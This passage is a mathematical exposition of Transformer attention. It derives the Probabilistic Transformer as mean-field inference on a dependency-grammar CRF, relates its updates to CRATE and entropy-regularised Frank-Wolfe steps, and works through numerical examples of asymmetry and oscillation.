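The Token Statistics Transformer starts from a slightly different objective than CRATE, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the role of the algorithm. CRATE's own objective is enough to do that. With $Y_k = U_k^\top X$, the exact gradient of $R^c$ has two equivalent forms:

$$\gamma\sum_{k=1}^K U_kY_k\big(I+\gamma Y_k^\top Y_k\big)^{-1} = \gamma\sum_{k=1}^K U_k\big(I+\gamma Y_kY_k^\top\big)^{-1}Y_k.$$

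The matrix on the left compares every pair of tokens, while the one on the right compares pairs of coordinates, so its size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. In CRATE-Base, the right-hand matrix has 64 rows per head and the left-hand matrix has 197. Exact descent on CRATE's objective therefore doesn't need pairwise token scores, and avoiding them would make the inverse smaller.

The truncated series can also be computed without the scores, because $Y_k(Y_k^\top Y_k) = (Y_kY_k^\top)Y_k$. The scores become necessary only when the softmax replaces $Y_k^\top Y_k$, since it acts on each score separately. The next table shows the position of the first token after one step under four treatments of the gradient. It uses the two pairs of tokens from the earlier example, with one head covering the plane, $\gamma = 1$ and a step size of 1.

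| Treatment of the gradient | Needs pairwise scores | Starting from $e_1, e_2$ | Starting from two copies of $(0.71, 0.71)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No | (0.50, 0) | (0.47, 0.47) |
| First two terms of the series | No | (1, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Two terms, with softmax | Yes | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Diagonal bound | No | (0.50, 0) | (0.35, 0.35) |

All four rows come from the same objective, but only the softmax version moves $e_1$ towards $e_2$. For this pair, the diagonal bound gives the exact result, so the version without pairwise scores is more faithful.

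*Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention* (Wen, Huang and Li, 2025) instead attributes the variety to the choice of a few representative vectors, which a layer compresses before passing the changes on to all the tokens. If the representatives are the tokens themselves, the result is CRATE's softmax attention. If they are the principal directions of the tokens, the result resembles linear attention, a family of methods that need less computation and have no softmax over pairs. Fixed directions give essentially the attention of the Token Statistics Transformer. But the paper uses the softmax approximation in the first case and the exact inverse in the other two. Using the exact inverse in the first case as well gives the same formula as in the second, up to the choice of $\varepsilon$. The difference between softmax and linear attention therefore comes from the approximation, not from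 the choice of representatives.

Wen and colleagues note that the approximation also inverts the sign of the step, and they use a learned step size to account for this. The step size can be positive or negative, so a trained layer can compress or decompress.

The form of attention affects accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared small models that differed only in their attention block, and CRATE's softmax attention reached 72.1% on ImageNet while the attention of the Token Statistics Transformer reached 68.5%. The objective can't explain this advantage, because it doesn't favour the softmax version and exact descent on it has no softmax. Buchanan and colleagues present convolutional networks, residual networks and Transformers as unrolled algorithms for compression. This may be a useful common description, but it fits too many architectures to explain much about why any one of them has its particular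 form.

Some objectives lead to a softmax more directly. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) describes softmax attention as one gradient step on an energy function. It then replaces gradient descent with other first-order and second-order methods, and gets different attention formulas from the same energy. An explanation of softmax attention therefore has to justify both the objective and the algorithm, and the softmax should follow from them without a substitution.

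## From word dependencies to attention: how the Probabilistic Transformer is derived

The derivation of the Probabilistic Transformer produces the softmax directly, as the solution of an optimisation problem. *Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) starts from dependency grammar, which describes a sentence by which word each word depends on. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". The model treats these dependencies and a hidden label for each word as unknown, and estimates both with a standard approximate method from statistics. Each round of that method looks a lot like an attention layer.

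### Labels, parents and scores

Each word $i$ has a hidden label $Z_i$, which takes one of $d$ values. Training determines what the labels mean, and one might come to stand for something like "plural noun". Each word also has a variable $H_i$ that identifies its parent, the word it depends on. (Linguists call the parent the "head" of the word, which is unrelated to attention heads.) A word can't be its own parent. To allow several kinds of dependency at once, the model has multiple channels. Each channel $c$ has its own parent variables $H_i^c$, but all channels share the same labels.

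These variables form a conditional random field (CRF). A CRF gives every joint assignment of the hidden variables a score that depends on the input, and the probability of the assignment is proportional to the exponential of its score. Here the score is

$$\sum_i s_i(Z_i) + \sum_c\sum_i T^c(Z_i, Z_{H_i^c}).$$

$s_i(a)$ measures how well label $a$ fits word $i$ out of context, and $T^c(a,b)$ measures how well a word with label $a$ goes with a parent that has label $b$. In CRF terms, $e^{s_i(Z_i)}$ is a unary factor because it involves one variable. The scores $T^c$ give ternary factors, which link the three variables $Z_i$, $Z_j$ and $H_i^c$. A ternary factor equals $e^{T^c(Z_i,Z_j)}$ if word $j$ is the parent of word $i$, and 1 otherwise.

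A parser normally requires the dependencies to form a tree. Wu and Tu drop that requirement to keep inference simple. In their basic model every word has a parent in the sentence, so following the parents from any word always leads into a loop.

### Mean-field inference

Computing the exact distribution over labels and parents is infeasible for realistic sentences. The model that Wu and Tu trained to predict masked words has 384 labels and 16 channels, so a ten-word sentence has more than $10^{178}$ possible joint assignments.

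Mean-field inference approximates the joint distribution by a product of separate distributions, one for each variable. Let $x_i$ be the vector of label probabilities of word $i$, and let $A^c_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ is the parent of word $i$ in channel $c$. The vectors $x_i$ are the tokens of this architecture. The best product, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to the true distribution, minimises

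$$-\sum_i s_i^\top x_i \;-\; \sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}A^c_{ij}\,x_i^\top T^c x_j \;-\; \text{the entropies of all the distributions}.$$

The first two terms are the negative expected score, and they favour assignments that fit well. The entropies favour spread-out distributions.

If all the distributions but one are fixed, the objective is a linear function of the remaining one, minus its entropy. This has the form $-g^\top x + \sum_a x(a)\log x(a)$, where $x$ is the remaining distribution and $g$ is a fixed vector. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to one, gives the minimum at $x = \mathrm{softmax}(g)$. So the update computes the expected score of each value the variable could take and applies a softmax. Unlike the softmax in CRATE, this one solves its subproblem exactly.

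For this CRF, one round consists of the following updates, where $\tau_H$ is an entropy weight that acts as a softmax temperature:

$$F^c_{ij} = x_i^\top T^c x_j, \qquad A^c_{ij} = \frac{e^{F^c_{ij}/\tau_H}}{\sum_{l\neq i}e^{F^c_{il}/\tau_H}},$$

$$g_i = \sum_c\sum_{j\neq i}\big(A^c_{ij}\,T^c x_j + A^c_{ji}\,T^{c\top}x_j\big), \qquad x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}(s_i + g_i).$$

The vector $g_i$ is the message that word $i$ receives from the rest of the sentence. It has two parts because word $i$ appears in the ternary factors both as a dependent and as a parent. The part with $A^c_{ij}$ comes from its possible parents, and the part with $A^c_{ji}$ comes from its possible dependents.

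Inference starts from $x_i = \mathrm{softmax}(s_i)$ and runs for a fixed number of rounds. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can learn the scores $s$ and $T^c$ from an ordinary task loss. Turning mean-field steps into network layers was already common in parsing, and *Modeling Label Correlations for Second-Order Semantic Dependency Parsing with Mean-Field Inference* (2022) lists several earlier parsers that do this. Wu and Tu added the hidden word labels, which give each word a representation that depends on its context.

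Wu and Tu update the parents first and use the result to update the labels. They had initially tried updating both simultaneously, but the parent distributions start out uniform, so in the first round every word received nearly the same message and ended up with nearly the same label distribution.

Mean-field inference never raises its objective if it updates one distribution at a time. Updating all the parent distributions together doesn't raise it either, because no term of the objective involves two of them. But some terms involve more than one label distribution, and the Probabilistic Transformer updates all the label distributions at once. According to *Principled Parallel Mean-Field Inference for Discrete Random Fields* (2015), such parallel updates are not guaranteed to converge and often make the objective oscillate.

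Two words, each of which must be the other's parent, are enough to show the problem. Suppose there are two labels, the unary scores are zero, and $T$ gives a score of about 1.37 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ. If the probabilities of label 1 are 0.9 and 0.1, a parallel update changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the next one changes them back, and the words never agree. Updating the first word before the second gives 0.1 for both, so they agree after one pass. *Stability of Sequential and Parallel Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in other models, where sequential updates usually converge more slowly but can be more stable.

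### From messages to queries, keys and values

With the token vectors as the columns of $X$ and the unary scores as the columns of $S$, the round becomes

$$F^c = X^\top T^c X, \qquad G = \sum_c\big(T^c X A^{c\top} + T^{c\top} X A^c\big), \qquad X \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}(S + G),$$

where the last softmax runs over each column. $A^c$ is the row-wise softmax of $F^c/\tau_H$ with zeros on the diagonal. It is an attention matrix, and a channel is an attention head.

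The queries and keys come from a factorisation that Wu and Tu introduce to save parameters. They write $T^c = U_cV_c^\top$, where $U_c$ and $V_c$ have $d$ rows and $p$ columns. With 384 labels, 16 channels and $p = 64$, this reduces the number of ternary scores to learn from 2.36 million to 0.79 million. The score between two words is then

$$F^c_{ij} = (U_c^\top x_i)^\top(V_c^\top x_j),$$

the inner product of a query and a key. Since $x_i$ is a list of probabilities, the query is an average of the rows of $U_c$, weighted by how likely each label is. The message becomes

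$$g_i = \sum_c\Big(U_c\sum_{j\neq i}A^c_{ij}\,V_c^\top x_j \;+\; V_c\sum_{j\neq i}A^c_{ji}\,U_c^\top x_j\Big).$$

The first part has the form of standard attention. The keys also serve as values, and the output matrix is the transpose of the query matrix. The second part, which has no counterpart in standard attention, applies attention in the reverse direction. It takes its weights from a column of the attention matrix instead of a row, uses the queries as values, and maps the result through $V_c$.

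To remove the second part, Wu and Tu assume that every $T^c$ is symmetric. The scores $F^c$ are then symmetric too, and they conclude that the same holds for $A^c$. If so, the two parts are equal, and the message simplifies to

$$g_i = 2\sum_c U_c\sum_{j\neq i}A^c_{ij}\,V_c^\top x_j.$$

The factor of 2 is harmless, because doubling both $T^c$ and $\tau_H$ would have the same effect. But the conclusion about $A^c$ is wrong in general, since a row-wise softmax of a symmetric matrix is usually not symmetric.

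### One update by hand

This example has three words, one channel and two labels. At some point during inference, the words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 for label 1. The score $T$ is 2 when both labels are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it is symmetric. The unary scores are zero and $\tau_H = \tfrac12$.

The score between two words is twice the product of their probabilities for label 1. It is 0.9 for words 1 and 2, 0.2 for words 1 and 3, and 0.36 for words 2 and 3. Dividing by $\tau_H$ doubles the scores, and a softmax over each row then gives the attention weights.

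| | Weight on word 1 | Weight on word 2 | Weight on word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | – | 0.802 | 0.198 |
| Word 2 | 0.746 | – | 0.254 |
| Word 3 | 0.421 | 0.579 | – |

Word 1 attends to word 2 with weight 0.802, while word 2 attends to word 1 with weight 0.746. Each pair's score is the same in both directions, but each row has its own normalising sum $R_i = \sum_{l\neq i}e^{F_{il}/\tau_H}$, so $A_{ji} = A_{ij}R_i/R_j$. The attention matrix is symmetric only if all these sums are equal, and here they are 7.54, 8.10 and 3.55.

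The message to label 2 is zero for every word, so only the message to label 1 matters. For word 3, the possible parents contribute $2(0.421\times0.5 + 0.579\times0.9) = 1.463$, and the possible dependents contribute 0.654. The next table compares the exact message with the simplified one and with the contribution from parents alone. It also gives the total attention that each word receives from the others, which is its column sum in the table above. (All figures come from unrounded weights.)

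| | Attention received | Exact message | Simplified message | From parents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 1.167 | 3.035 | 3.046 | 1.523 |
| Word 2 | 1.382 | 1.882 | 1.696 | 0.848 |
| Word 3 | 0.451 | 2.118 | 2.927 | 1.463 |

The simplification replaces the messages from a word's dependents with a second copy of the messages from its parents. The result is nearly right for word 1. It is 10% too low for word 2, which receives the most attention, and 38% too high for word 3, which receives little attention from the other words. As a result, word 3's new probability for label 1 is 0.949 instead of 0.893.

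Assuming symmetry also makes the model less like a Transformer. If $U_cV_c^\top$ is symmetric and has rank $p$, then $V_c = U_cM$ for some symmetric $p\times p$ matrix $M$. The keys are then a fixed transformation of the queries, whereas a standard head learns the two separately. The simplest case is $V_c = U_c$, which ties all four matrices and gives essentially the attention head that CRATE derives, except that a token does not attend to itself.

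The models that Wu and Tu trained have another source of asymmetry. To make word order matter, they use a different score matrix for each distance between a word and its parent, with separate matrices for parents to the left and to the right. Distances beyond three words share one matrix per direction, so there are eight matrices per channel by default. The scores from word $i$ to word $j$ and from $j$ to $i$ therefore use different matrices, and $F^c$ needn't be symmetric even if each matrix is.

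### Messages from dependents

Messages from dependents carry useful linguistic information. If a channel gives a high score to an article whose parent is a noun, then "the" in "the dog barked" is good evidence that "dog" is a noun. This evidence reaches "dog" because "dog" is the likely parent of "the". If the update left out dependents, "dog" would receive messages mainly from its own likely parent, "barked".

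Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) derived the same two parts differently in *Energy Transformer*. They designed an energy function for the tokens and built a layer that reduces this energy when applied repeatedly. The energy's gradient with respect to a token contains ordinary attention and a second term from the tokens that attend to that token. They point out that standard attention lacks the second term and that their layer needs it to minimise the energy.

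The two models agree because their attention terms come from the same function. In the mean-field objective, with $\tau_H$ as the weight on the entropy of the parent distributions, one can minimise over those distributions exactly. The terms that involve them then reduce to

$$-\tau_H\sum_c\sum_i\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{F^c_{ij}/\tau_H},$$

which is the attention energy of Hoover and colleagues in different notation. They apply it to layer-normalised vectors and move the tokens in small steps. The Probabilistic Transformer applies it to label probabilities and replaces them entirely in each round.

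Attention without the second part can still be an exact gradient step, but on a different objective. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) give each token its own energy and hold the tokens it attends to fixed at their old values. One gradient step then gives ordinary multi-head attention, with the key matrix tied to the value matrix and the query matrix tied to the output matrix, as in the Probabilistic Transformer. The second part is absent because each token's step ignores its effect on the other tokens' energies. However, the derivation no longer provides a single function of the whole sentence that the updates lower together.

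This version suits models that generate text, where a mask hides later words. If a later word depended on an earlier one, the second part of the message would carry information from the later word back to the earlier one, which the mask has to prevent. So a masked Transformer can't use the full mean-field update of this CRF.

### Topics in place of a feed-forward block

The basic model has no counterpart to a feed-forward block. In an appendix, Wu and Tu add one by giving each word another hidden variable $G_i$, which takes one of $m$ values. In *Probabilistic Transformer*, a set of slides named after the paper, Tu describes these values as topics. A binary factor, which links two variables, scores each combination of topic and label using an $m \times d$ matrix $B$.

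The mean-field update for the topic of word $i$ is $\mathrm{softmax}(Bx_i)$. The topic then sends the word's label the message

$$B^\top\mathrm{softmax}(Bx_i),$$

which the label update adds to $s_i + g_i$. This has the form of a feed-forward block, except that the second matrix has to be the transpose of the first and there are no biases. The nonlinearity differs as well. ReLU treats each hidden unit separately, while the softmax makes the units compete for a total of one. The block therefore works like attention to $m$ fixed vectors, the rows of $B$, which are the same for every sentence.

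It also runs alongside attention, whereas the feed-forward block of a standard layer receives attention's output. Tu compares this to GPT-J, a language model that runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel. Wu and Tu describe two other designs. In one, topics compete with words to be a word's parent. In the other, each channel has its own topic variable.

### What else differs from a standard layer

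The matrices are tied because each channel has a single score matrix $T^c$, which determines both how strongly two words attend to each other and what they pass on. Wu and Tu caution that tying the key and value matrices of a standard Transformer may make it worse at some tasks.

All rounds perform inference in the same CRF, so they use the same scores. A few variants of the standard Transformer, such as the Universal Transformer and ALBERT, also share their matrices across layers. Sharing the scores gives the Probabilistic Transformer one objective for the whole forward pass, which CRATE lacks.

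A word never attends to itself, since it can't be its own parent. Wu and Tu describe this as a zero on the diagonal of the score matrix, but the softmax turns a score of zero into a positive weight. In the example, a zero score would give word 1 a weight of 0.117 on itself. The diagonal scores must be minus infinity for those weights to be zero.

There is no residual connection either. Each round adds the message to the word's original score $s_i$, while the old token $x_i$ affects its own update only through the attention weights (and through the topic, if there is one). A standard Transformer uses the original word directly only in its first layer. Wu and Tu also tried damping, which averages the new value of $s_i + g_i$ with the previous round's value. With equal weights, they find this similar to a residual connection.

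Each round ends with an extra softmax, which turns $s_i + g_i$ back into probabilities. Wu and Tu compare it to the layer normalisation at the start of a block, since both control the size of the tokens. But the softmax also makes every entry positive and the entries sum to one, so a large probability for one label leaves less for the rest. Wu and Tu skip the softmax in the last round and use $s_i + g_i$ as the word's final representation, because this worked better in practice.

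### Resemblance or equivalence

In 2023, Wu and Tu wrote that their model bears a "striking resemblance" to a Transformer. Tu similarly puts an approximation sign between the parent distributions and attention weights, and states the assumption of symmetric factors. Two April 2026 papers from Tu's group describe the relation differently. *Scaling Probabilistic Transformer via Efficient Cross-Scale Hyperparameter Transfer* (Kuang, Wu and Tu, 2026) describes a "substantial similarity", while *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that attention plus the feed-forward block is "mathematically equivalent" to mean-field inference on a CRF.

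The derivation supports the 2023 wording. With both parts of the message, a round of the Probabilistic Transformer is exactly a round of mean-field updates, with none of the approximations that CRATE needs. This identity applies only to the Probabilistic Transformer's own layer. Standard Transformers would be equivalent to it only if every set of standard weights corresponded to some CRF of this kind. But in a standard head, one can change the value matrix without changing the attention weights, whereas in the CRF the same matrix $V_c$ determines both.

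The update that Xiong and colleagues present as mean-field inference is also incomplete. It includes messages from a word's possible parents but not from its dependents, and they don't assume symmetry to justify this. Kuang and colleagues write down an energy with the full ternary term, but the label update they derive from it omits the same messages. In the example, this omission changes the message to word 3 from 2.118 to 1.463. The resulting formula looks more like standard attention, but it is no longer the mean-field update for the CRF they define.

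The claim about the feed-forward block has a similar gap. Xiong and colleagues state that the topic message becomes a standard feed-forward transformation if the topic factor is Gaussian. But if the topic is a Gaussian variable whose mean depends linearly on the label vector, the message is proportional to $B^\top Bx_i$, which is linear in the token, and a feed-forward block needs a nonlinearity.

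Xiong and colleagues use the claimed equivalence to argue that one can program a Transformer by editing its factor graph, the diagram of variables and factors that defines a CRF. For example, when one data series follows another after a known delay, they add a factor that links the two series at that delay and derive the extra message from it. This is an advantage of a model built from a CRF, but a trained standard Transformer can't necessarily be edited in the same way, because its weights need not correspond to any set of factors. Wu and Tu similarly warned in 2023 that the connection they had found did not mean their model could be used directly to interpret or modify Transformers.

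## Why the Probabilistic Transformer's updates are Frank-Wolfe steps

In an appendix, Wu and Tu show that their mean-field updates are also steps of an entropy-regularised form of the Frank-Wolfe optimisation algorithm. This description accounts for the entropy weight $\tau_H$, which plain mean-field inference lacks. There are convergence theorems for the algorithm, but the model does not generally meet their conditions.

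### From the Frank-Wolfe method to the softmax

Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published their method in 1956. It minimises a function $E$ over a convex set $\mathcal C$, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each iteration replaces $E$ by its linear approximation at the current point $x$, finds the point of $\mathcal C$ where that approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way there:

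$$q = \arg\min_{q'\in\mathcal C}\nabla E(x)^\top q', \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,(q - x), \qquad 0\le\eta\le 1.$$

The new point lies between $x$ and $q$, so it can't leave the set.

For a probability distribution, $\mathcal C$ is the simplex, the set of vectors with non-negative entries that add up to one. The linear problem is to minimise $b^\top q$ over the simplex for a given vector $b$. This product is an average of the entries of $b$ with weights $q$, so it is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest entry. The solution is therefore a corner of the simplex, a distribution that gives one label probability one.

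Putting all the probability on the smallest entry makes the method useless as a trainable layer. A small change in $b$ normally doesn't change which entry is smallest, so $q$ stays the same and backpropagation gets a gradient of zero. In *Regularized Frank-Wolfe for Dense CRFs*, Lê-Huu and Alahari (2021) found that training with the plain method made no progress when they put a CRF on top of an image network to label every pixel.

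They fixed it by adding a convex function $r$ to the linear problem:

$$q = \arg\min_{q'\in\mathcal C}\big\{\nabla E(x)^\top q' + r(q')\big\}.$$

The method now minimises $E + r$ but linearises only $E$. If $r = -\tau H$, where $H(q) = -\sum_a q_a\log q_a$ is the entropy, the solution to the linearised problem at each step is a softmax.

**Lemma.** For any vector $b$ and any $\tau > 0$, the function $b^\top q - \tau H(q)$ has exactly one minimum on the simplex, at $q^* = \mathrm{softmax}(-b/\tau)$.

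Wu and Tu prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter proof. Let $N = \sum_a e^{-b_a/\tau}$, so that $q^*_a = e^{-b_a/\tau}/N$. Taking logarithms gives $b_a = -\tau\log q^*_a - \tau\log N$. Substituting this into the function gives

$$b^\top q - \tau H(q) = \tau\sum_a q_a\log\frac{q_a}{q^*_a} \;-\; \tau\log N.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $q^*$. Since $\log u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$, the divergence is at least $\sum_a (q_a - q^*_a) = 0$, and it equals zero only when $q = q^*$.

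For example, if $b = (0, -1)$ and $\tau = 1$, the solution is $(0.27, 0.73)$, where the function equals $-1.31$. The corner $(0, 1)$ has a lower linear term but zero entropy, so the function equals $-1$ there. The table also includes another regulariser that Lê-Huu and Alahari tried, $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert q\rVert^2$. With this regulariser, the solution is the point of the simplex nearest to $-b/\tau$.

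| $\tau$ | With entropy | With squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 1 | (0.27, 0.73) | (0, 1) |
| 0.2 | (0.01, 0.99) | (0, 1) |
| towards 0 | towards (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The softmax therefore comes from choosing entropy as the regulariser. With squared length instead, the same algorithm gives weights that can be exactly zero. In the pixel-labelling experiments, when the CRF was trained together with the stronger of two image networks, this version scored 85.1 and mean-field inference scored 84.9 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. That gap is about as large as the variation between runs. The reason to prefer entropy in the Probabilistic Transformer is the statistical derivation, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence that mean-field inference minimises contains an entropy term.

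### The energy of the CRF

The energy of the CRF is the negative of its score. With a distribution in place of each choice of label or parent, it becomes the mean-field objective without the entropies:

$$E = -\sum_i s_i^\top x_i \;-\; \sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}A^c_{ij}\,x_i^\top T^c x_j.$$

This function is linear in each distribution separately. With the others held fixed, putting all of one distribution's probability on its best option therefore never raises $E$, so some definite choice of labels and parents attains the minimum. Without the entropy term, the Frank-Wolfe method would search for the single most probable assignment.

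The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial A^c_{ij}} = -x_i^\top T^c x_j = -F^c_{ij}, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = -s_i - g_i.$$

These are the attention scores and the messages of the mean-field derivation with their signs reversed. Now add $-\tau_Z H$ for each label distribution and $-\tau_H H$ for each parent distribution. The regularised problem splits into a separate problem for each distribution, and the lemma solves them all. The parents get the same softmax of $F^c_{ij}/\tau_H$ as before, and the label update gains an entropy weight of its own:

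$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{s_i + g_i}{\tau_Z}\Big).$$

Both updates assume a step size of 1, so each distribution moves all the way to the solution. If both weights are also 1, the updates are mean-field inference. Lê-Huu and Alahari proved this correspondence for a single entropy weight, and Wu and Tu extended the method to a separate weight for each variable. The result depends on the full message $g_i$, including the part from dependents.

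There is one mismatch with the model as trained. A Frank-Wolfe step computes all the gradients at the old point, while Wu and Tu update the parents first and use the new parents to update the labels. The description can absorb this. Updating the parents minimises $E + r$ over them exactly, which leaves a function of the labels alone. At that minimum, a small change in the parents has no first-order effect, so the gradient of the remaining function is still $-s_i - g_i$, with the new parents in $g_i$. One round is thus a Frank-Wolfe step on the labels, with the parents already eliminated. (A different use of the method, in *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025), concerns the positions of the token vectors instead of label probabilities.)

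### The two entropy weights

By default, Wu and Tu set $\tau_Z = 1$ and $\tau_H = 1/d$, where $d$ is the number of labels. They choose this $\tau_H$ to keep the attention scores from becoming too small. Suppose the entries of $T^c$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $v$, and every label is equally likely for every word. The score $x_i^\top T^c x_j$ is then an average of $d^2$ entries, so its variance is $v/d^2$. With 384 labels and $v = 1$, typical scores are around 0.003, and their softmax is almost uniform. Dividing by $\tau_H = 1/d$ multiplies the scores by $d$ and restores the variance to $v$.

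The $1/\sqrt p$ in standard attention has the same purpose. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product is a sum of $p$ terms and has variance $p$, so dividing by $\sqrt p$ brings the variance back to 1. The Probabilistic Transformer needs the opposite correction because its scores are averages, which shrink as the dimension grows, while standard scores are sums, which grow.

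The assumption of equally likely labels is only reasonable early on. In general the variance is $v\lVert x_i\rVert^2\lVert x_j\rVert^2$. If each word has one label with probability close to 1, the variance is close to $v$, and multiplying the scores by 384 then makes the softmax put almost all the probability on a single parent. In an example sentence from a trained model, Wu and Tu found that the most probable parents had probabilities close to 1. They took this as a sign of strong compatibility between the labels, but the small entropy weight could also produce such high probabilities.

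"Probabilistic Transformer" leaves $\tau_Z$ at 1 because, by its calculation, the variance of the message to a label depends on sentence length, so no fixed weight could correct it. That calculation looks wrong for the basic model, because a word's attention weights add up to one however many words there are. Under the same assumptions, with attention also uniform, each channel contributes about $2v/d$ at any sentence length.

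When the scores are learned, only the ratio of the two weights matters, because dividing $s$, $T^c$ and $\tau_H$ by $\tau_Z$ gives the same updates with $\tau_Z = 1$. The ratio can't be absorbed into the scores in the same way, because $T^c$ sets the size of both the attention scores and the messages. At the default ratio, $E + r$ is no longer the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the CRF's distribution, even up to a constant. Strictly speaking, the trained model therefore performs entropic Frank-Wolfe inference rather than the mean-field inference that inspired the model.

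### The lemma and standard attention

The lemma applies to standard Transformers without any change. For token $i$ in one head, the attention weights are the distribution $a_i$ that maximises

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(Qx_i)^\top(Kx_j) + \sqrt p\,H(a_i).$$

The usual scaling factor is an entropy weight of $\sqrt p$. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) states this as a maximum-entropy principle, in which softmax attention is the least informative of all the rules for distributing attention that give the same average interaction between queries and keys. If each token must also receive a total weight of one from the others, the solution becomes the doubly stochastic attention used in the Sinkformer variant. With symmetric scores, that constraint would make the attention matrix symmetric, as Wu and Tu's simplified message requires. Ordinary softmax does not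 provide this symmetry.

The lemma is weak evidence about what Transformers do. Any list of positive weights that add up to one is the softmax of its own logarithms, so it solves a problem of this kind for some $b$. The lemma holds equally for a network with random parameters and a trained one. The optimum is also only for one token in one head, with the scores held fixed.

The lemma also does not apply to the value, output or feed-forward matrices, since they do not appear in this small problem. To make the whole layer a Frank-Wolfe step, one would need an energy whose gradient contains all of the layer's matrices.

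### When the method converges

Wu and Tu cite a convergence rate of $O(1/\sqrt t)$ after $t$ iterations, "for suitable stepsize schemes", and say that their extension inherits it. The underlying theorem measures progress by the gap

$$S(x) = \nabla E(x)^\top(x - q) + r(x) - r(q),$$

which is how much the regularised linear problem improves when $x$ moves to its solution $q$. The gap is zero exactly at the stationary points of $E + r$, where an update changes nothing. The theorem bounds the smallest gap among the iterations so far.

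Two numbers determine which step sizes are safe. $L$ is the largest upward curvature of $E$ in any direction, and $\sigma$ is the smallest curvature of the regulariser. For a regulariser that is convex but may be flat in places, Lê-Huu and Alahari give the rate $O(1/\sqrt t)$, provided that each step size comes from a line search or from a formula involving $L$. Entropy is never flat, and for such regularisers they prove a better rate, $O(1/t)$. A constant step size then also works, as long as

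$$\eta < \frac{2\sigma}{L + \sigma}.$$

So Wu and Tu quote a slower rate than the one available, but the model doesn't meet the conditions for either in general. It always takes full steps, $\eta = 1$, which the condition allows only if $L < \sigma$. That would require the entropy to curve more than the energy, and training doesn't constrain the scores to ensure this. Wu and Tu also ran the model for only five rounds to predict masked words and one for a sentiment task, and a bound that shrinks like $1/t$ guarantees little after so few.

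Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the lowest one. Lower energy doesn't guarantee better predictions either. In one comparison on a pixel-labelling benchmark, Lê-Huu and Alahari's entropic method with $\tau = 0.3$ reached much lower energy than mean-field inference, but its overlap score was only slightly higher, at 83.48 compared with 83.45.

### Two variables that never agree

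Simultaneous full steps can make two words swap labels forever, as in the earlier example. A version with a stronger coupling shows what happens to the objective. Two variables each have two possible labels, and the pair scores 5 if the labels agree and 0 if they differ. The objective is $-5\,x_1^\top x_2 - H(x_1) - H(x_2)$. The variables start at $x_1 = (0.98, 0.02)$ and $x_2 = (0.02, 0.98)$. The table gives each variable's probability of label 1.

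| Round | Updated together | Objective | Updated in turn | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.980 and 0.020 | −0.392 | 0.980 and 0.020 | −0.392 |
| 1 | 0.008 and 0.992 | −0.176 | 0.008 and 0.007 | −5.014 |
| 2 | 0.993 and 0.007 | −0.158 | 0.007 and 0.007 | −5.014 |
| 3 | 0.007 and 0.993 | −0.157 | 0.007 and 0.007 | −5.014 |

When they update together, they keep swapping and the objective ends up higher than at the start, but one round of updating in turn brings them almost to the minimum.

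In a two-word sentence, the Probabilistic Transformer has this coupling if matching labels score 2.5, because each word counts once as parent and once as dependent. Its updates can oscillate even though the model adds the unary scores back in every round. Suppose these scores alone would give the two words probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for label 1. The first word's probability then goes from 0.98 to 0.29, 0.998, 0.25 and 0.998, and keeps alternating between the last two values, so the output depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

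We know when this starts to happen in simple cases. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that a softmax with temperature $\tau$ changes by at most $1/(2\tau)$ times the change in its input, and that $1/(2\tau)$ is the smallest constant for which this holds. If the scores depend linearly on the other distributions, with a coupling of strength $K$, one simultaneous update multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most $K/(2\tau)$. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) uses this to prove that full simultaneous updates converge to the same answer from every start if $K < 2\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ this requires a coupling below 2, so a coupling of 5 is well outside the guaranteed range.

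In the two-variable example with no unary scores, a coupling below 2 leaves only one fixed point, at which both variables are undecided. The variables can settle on a shared label by themselves only when the coupling is too strong for Wang's guarantee. The result doesn't apply directly to longer sentences, because the attention weights change along with the labels and the scores are no longer linear.

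Wu and Tu don't report how the objective changes from round to round, so their paper doesn't show how often trained models oscillate. Results from other CRFs are mixed. In a model that locates football players from several cameras, *Principled Parallel Mean-Field Inference for Discrete Random Fields* reports a detection accuracy of 0.03 with full parallel updates and 0.83 with damped ones. On an image segmentation benchmark in the same paper, full parallel updates did about as well as the simplest damped ones. Training may also mask oscillation, because the number of rounds is fixed and the weights can adapt to whatever the last round produces, whether or not the objective fell along the way.

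### Smaller steps and damping

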